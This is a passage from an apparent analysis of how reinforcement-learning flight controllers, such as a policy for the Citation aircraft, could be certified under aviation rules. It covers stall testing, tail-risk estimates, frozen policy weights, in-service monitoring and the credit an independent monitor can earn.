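Existing rules cover some of the behaviour that tracking error misses. Large aeroplanes must heavily damp short-period oscillations, the fairly quick pitching motions that follow a disturbance. They must also be capable of continued safe flight and landing after a control surface jams in any position it normally reaches. The rules contain no target for nMAE.

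In the tests by Homola and colleagues, the Conservative controllers had the lowest tracking error but oscillated strongly with a jammed rudder, so that accuracy would not help to show compliance. The Risky policy trained by Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia failed to track its commands after a rudder jam. A developer would need to establish whether 15 degrees is a normal rudder position at the aircraft's speed and then show that the aircraft could still land.

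A simulator can supply some of this evidence. For flight behaviour, US rules accept tests on the aircraft or calculations "based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". Pitch-ups simulated in DASMAT would fail that condition because DASMAT's pitching moment is inaccurate.

The stalls recorded in Delft's Citation would be a good starting point for a better model. In standard stall tests, pilots slow the aircraft by no more than 1 knot per second, and additional turning stalls allow up to 3 knots per second. The wings-level recordings are close to the 1-knot rate. In the simulated 45-degree pitch-up, the aircraft would lose more than 2 knots per second even at full thrust and ignoring drag. A model that matched only the gentle stalls would therefore still need evidence from faster ones.

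If an aircraft has a limiter that prevents stalls, regulators can set special conditions that replace some of the usual stall tests with tests of the limiter. A developer relying on a controller's learned caution would find it harder to define such tests, because the controller has no stated maximum angle of attack.

### Tail behaviour and the frozen policy

A conventional CVaR figure can contribute little to certification because the probability targets are so low. At level C, the target for a major failure is one in 100,000 hours, or about one in 4.5 million test flights of 80 seconds. A 5 per cent CVaR would average a flight with such a failure with about 225,000 others. For a catastrophic failure, it would average the flight with more than 2 billion others. CVaR remains useful for comparing how badly controllers behave in fairly unusual conditions, but the safety case needs a direct estimate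 of each hazard's frequency.

For a major failure, about 300,000 hours without a failure would support the target with 95 per cent confidence. Ten processor cores, each running the simulator at 100 times real-time speed, would complete them in less than two weeks. The result would hold only for the modelled gusts, faults and aerodynamics, so the developer would also have to show how it changes under less favourable assumptions.

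All of this evidence applies to one set of weights, not to other controllers trained with the same reward and risk setting. Ribeiro and colleagues would require a new certification process after any change at level A and after retraining at level B. If a developer retrained the Citation policy after discovering a stall, they would have to repeat much of the earlier testing, including tests of manoeuvres that seemed unrelated to the fault.

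A controller that changes its risk setting in flight would be a borderline case. The quadcopter that Liu and colleagues tested adjusts its risk setting with a fixed formula and does not change its network weights, so its controller could count as frozen software under rules that prohibit learning in operation. However, the developer would have to test the full range of risk settings and the abrupt transitions between them.

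Evidence collection would continue after approval. Halldale quotes EASA as requiring organisations to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. For the Citation, useful indicators would be the smallest margin to stall on each flight and the number of times a monitor intervenes. Shrinking margins or more frequent interventions could reveal, well before an accident, that the aircraft is encountering conditions that its controller's training did not cover.

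### How much credit a monitor can earn

An independent monitor is the most plausible way to lower the assurance level required of the learned policy. If the policy and the monitor would both have to fail before the aircraft stalled, the system guidelines could allow level C for the policy, with level A for the monitor and its backup. Level C is also the highest level in the first issue of ED-324, but that issue does not cover policies trained by reinforcement learning.

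The policy would qualify for level C only if its failures were no worse than major while the monitor was working. Preventing a stall may not be enough, because if the policy made sudden pitch movements that seriously injured passengers, the failure would be hazardous and the policy would need level B. An angle-of-attack monitor would not necessarily stop such movements or a sustained oscillation at a safe angle, so the monitor would need separate limits on pitch rate, load and oscillation, and the developer would have to test each one.

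The monitor also needs more than separate software to be independent of the policy. Both may rely on the same angle-of-attack sensor, and they may share an error if the developer used the same inaccurate aerodynamic model to train the policy and set the monitor's limits. An authority would want separate sensors or a reliable cross-check, as well as flight data that the developer did not use to train the policy.

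The backup raises a commercial problem. Rules for large aeroplanes require that pilots can counteract a failure of an automatic control system by switching it off or overriding it, without exceptional skill. The aircraft must therefore remain controllable without the learned policy. If that takes a complete level A flight controller with its own accurate aircraft model, the developer still bears most of the cost that learned control was supposed to avoid.
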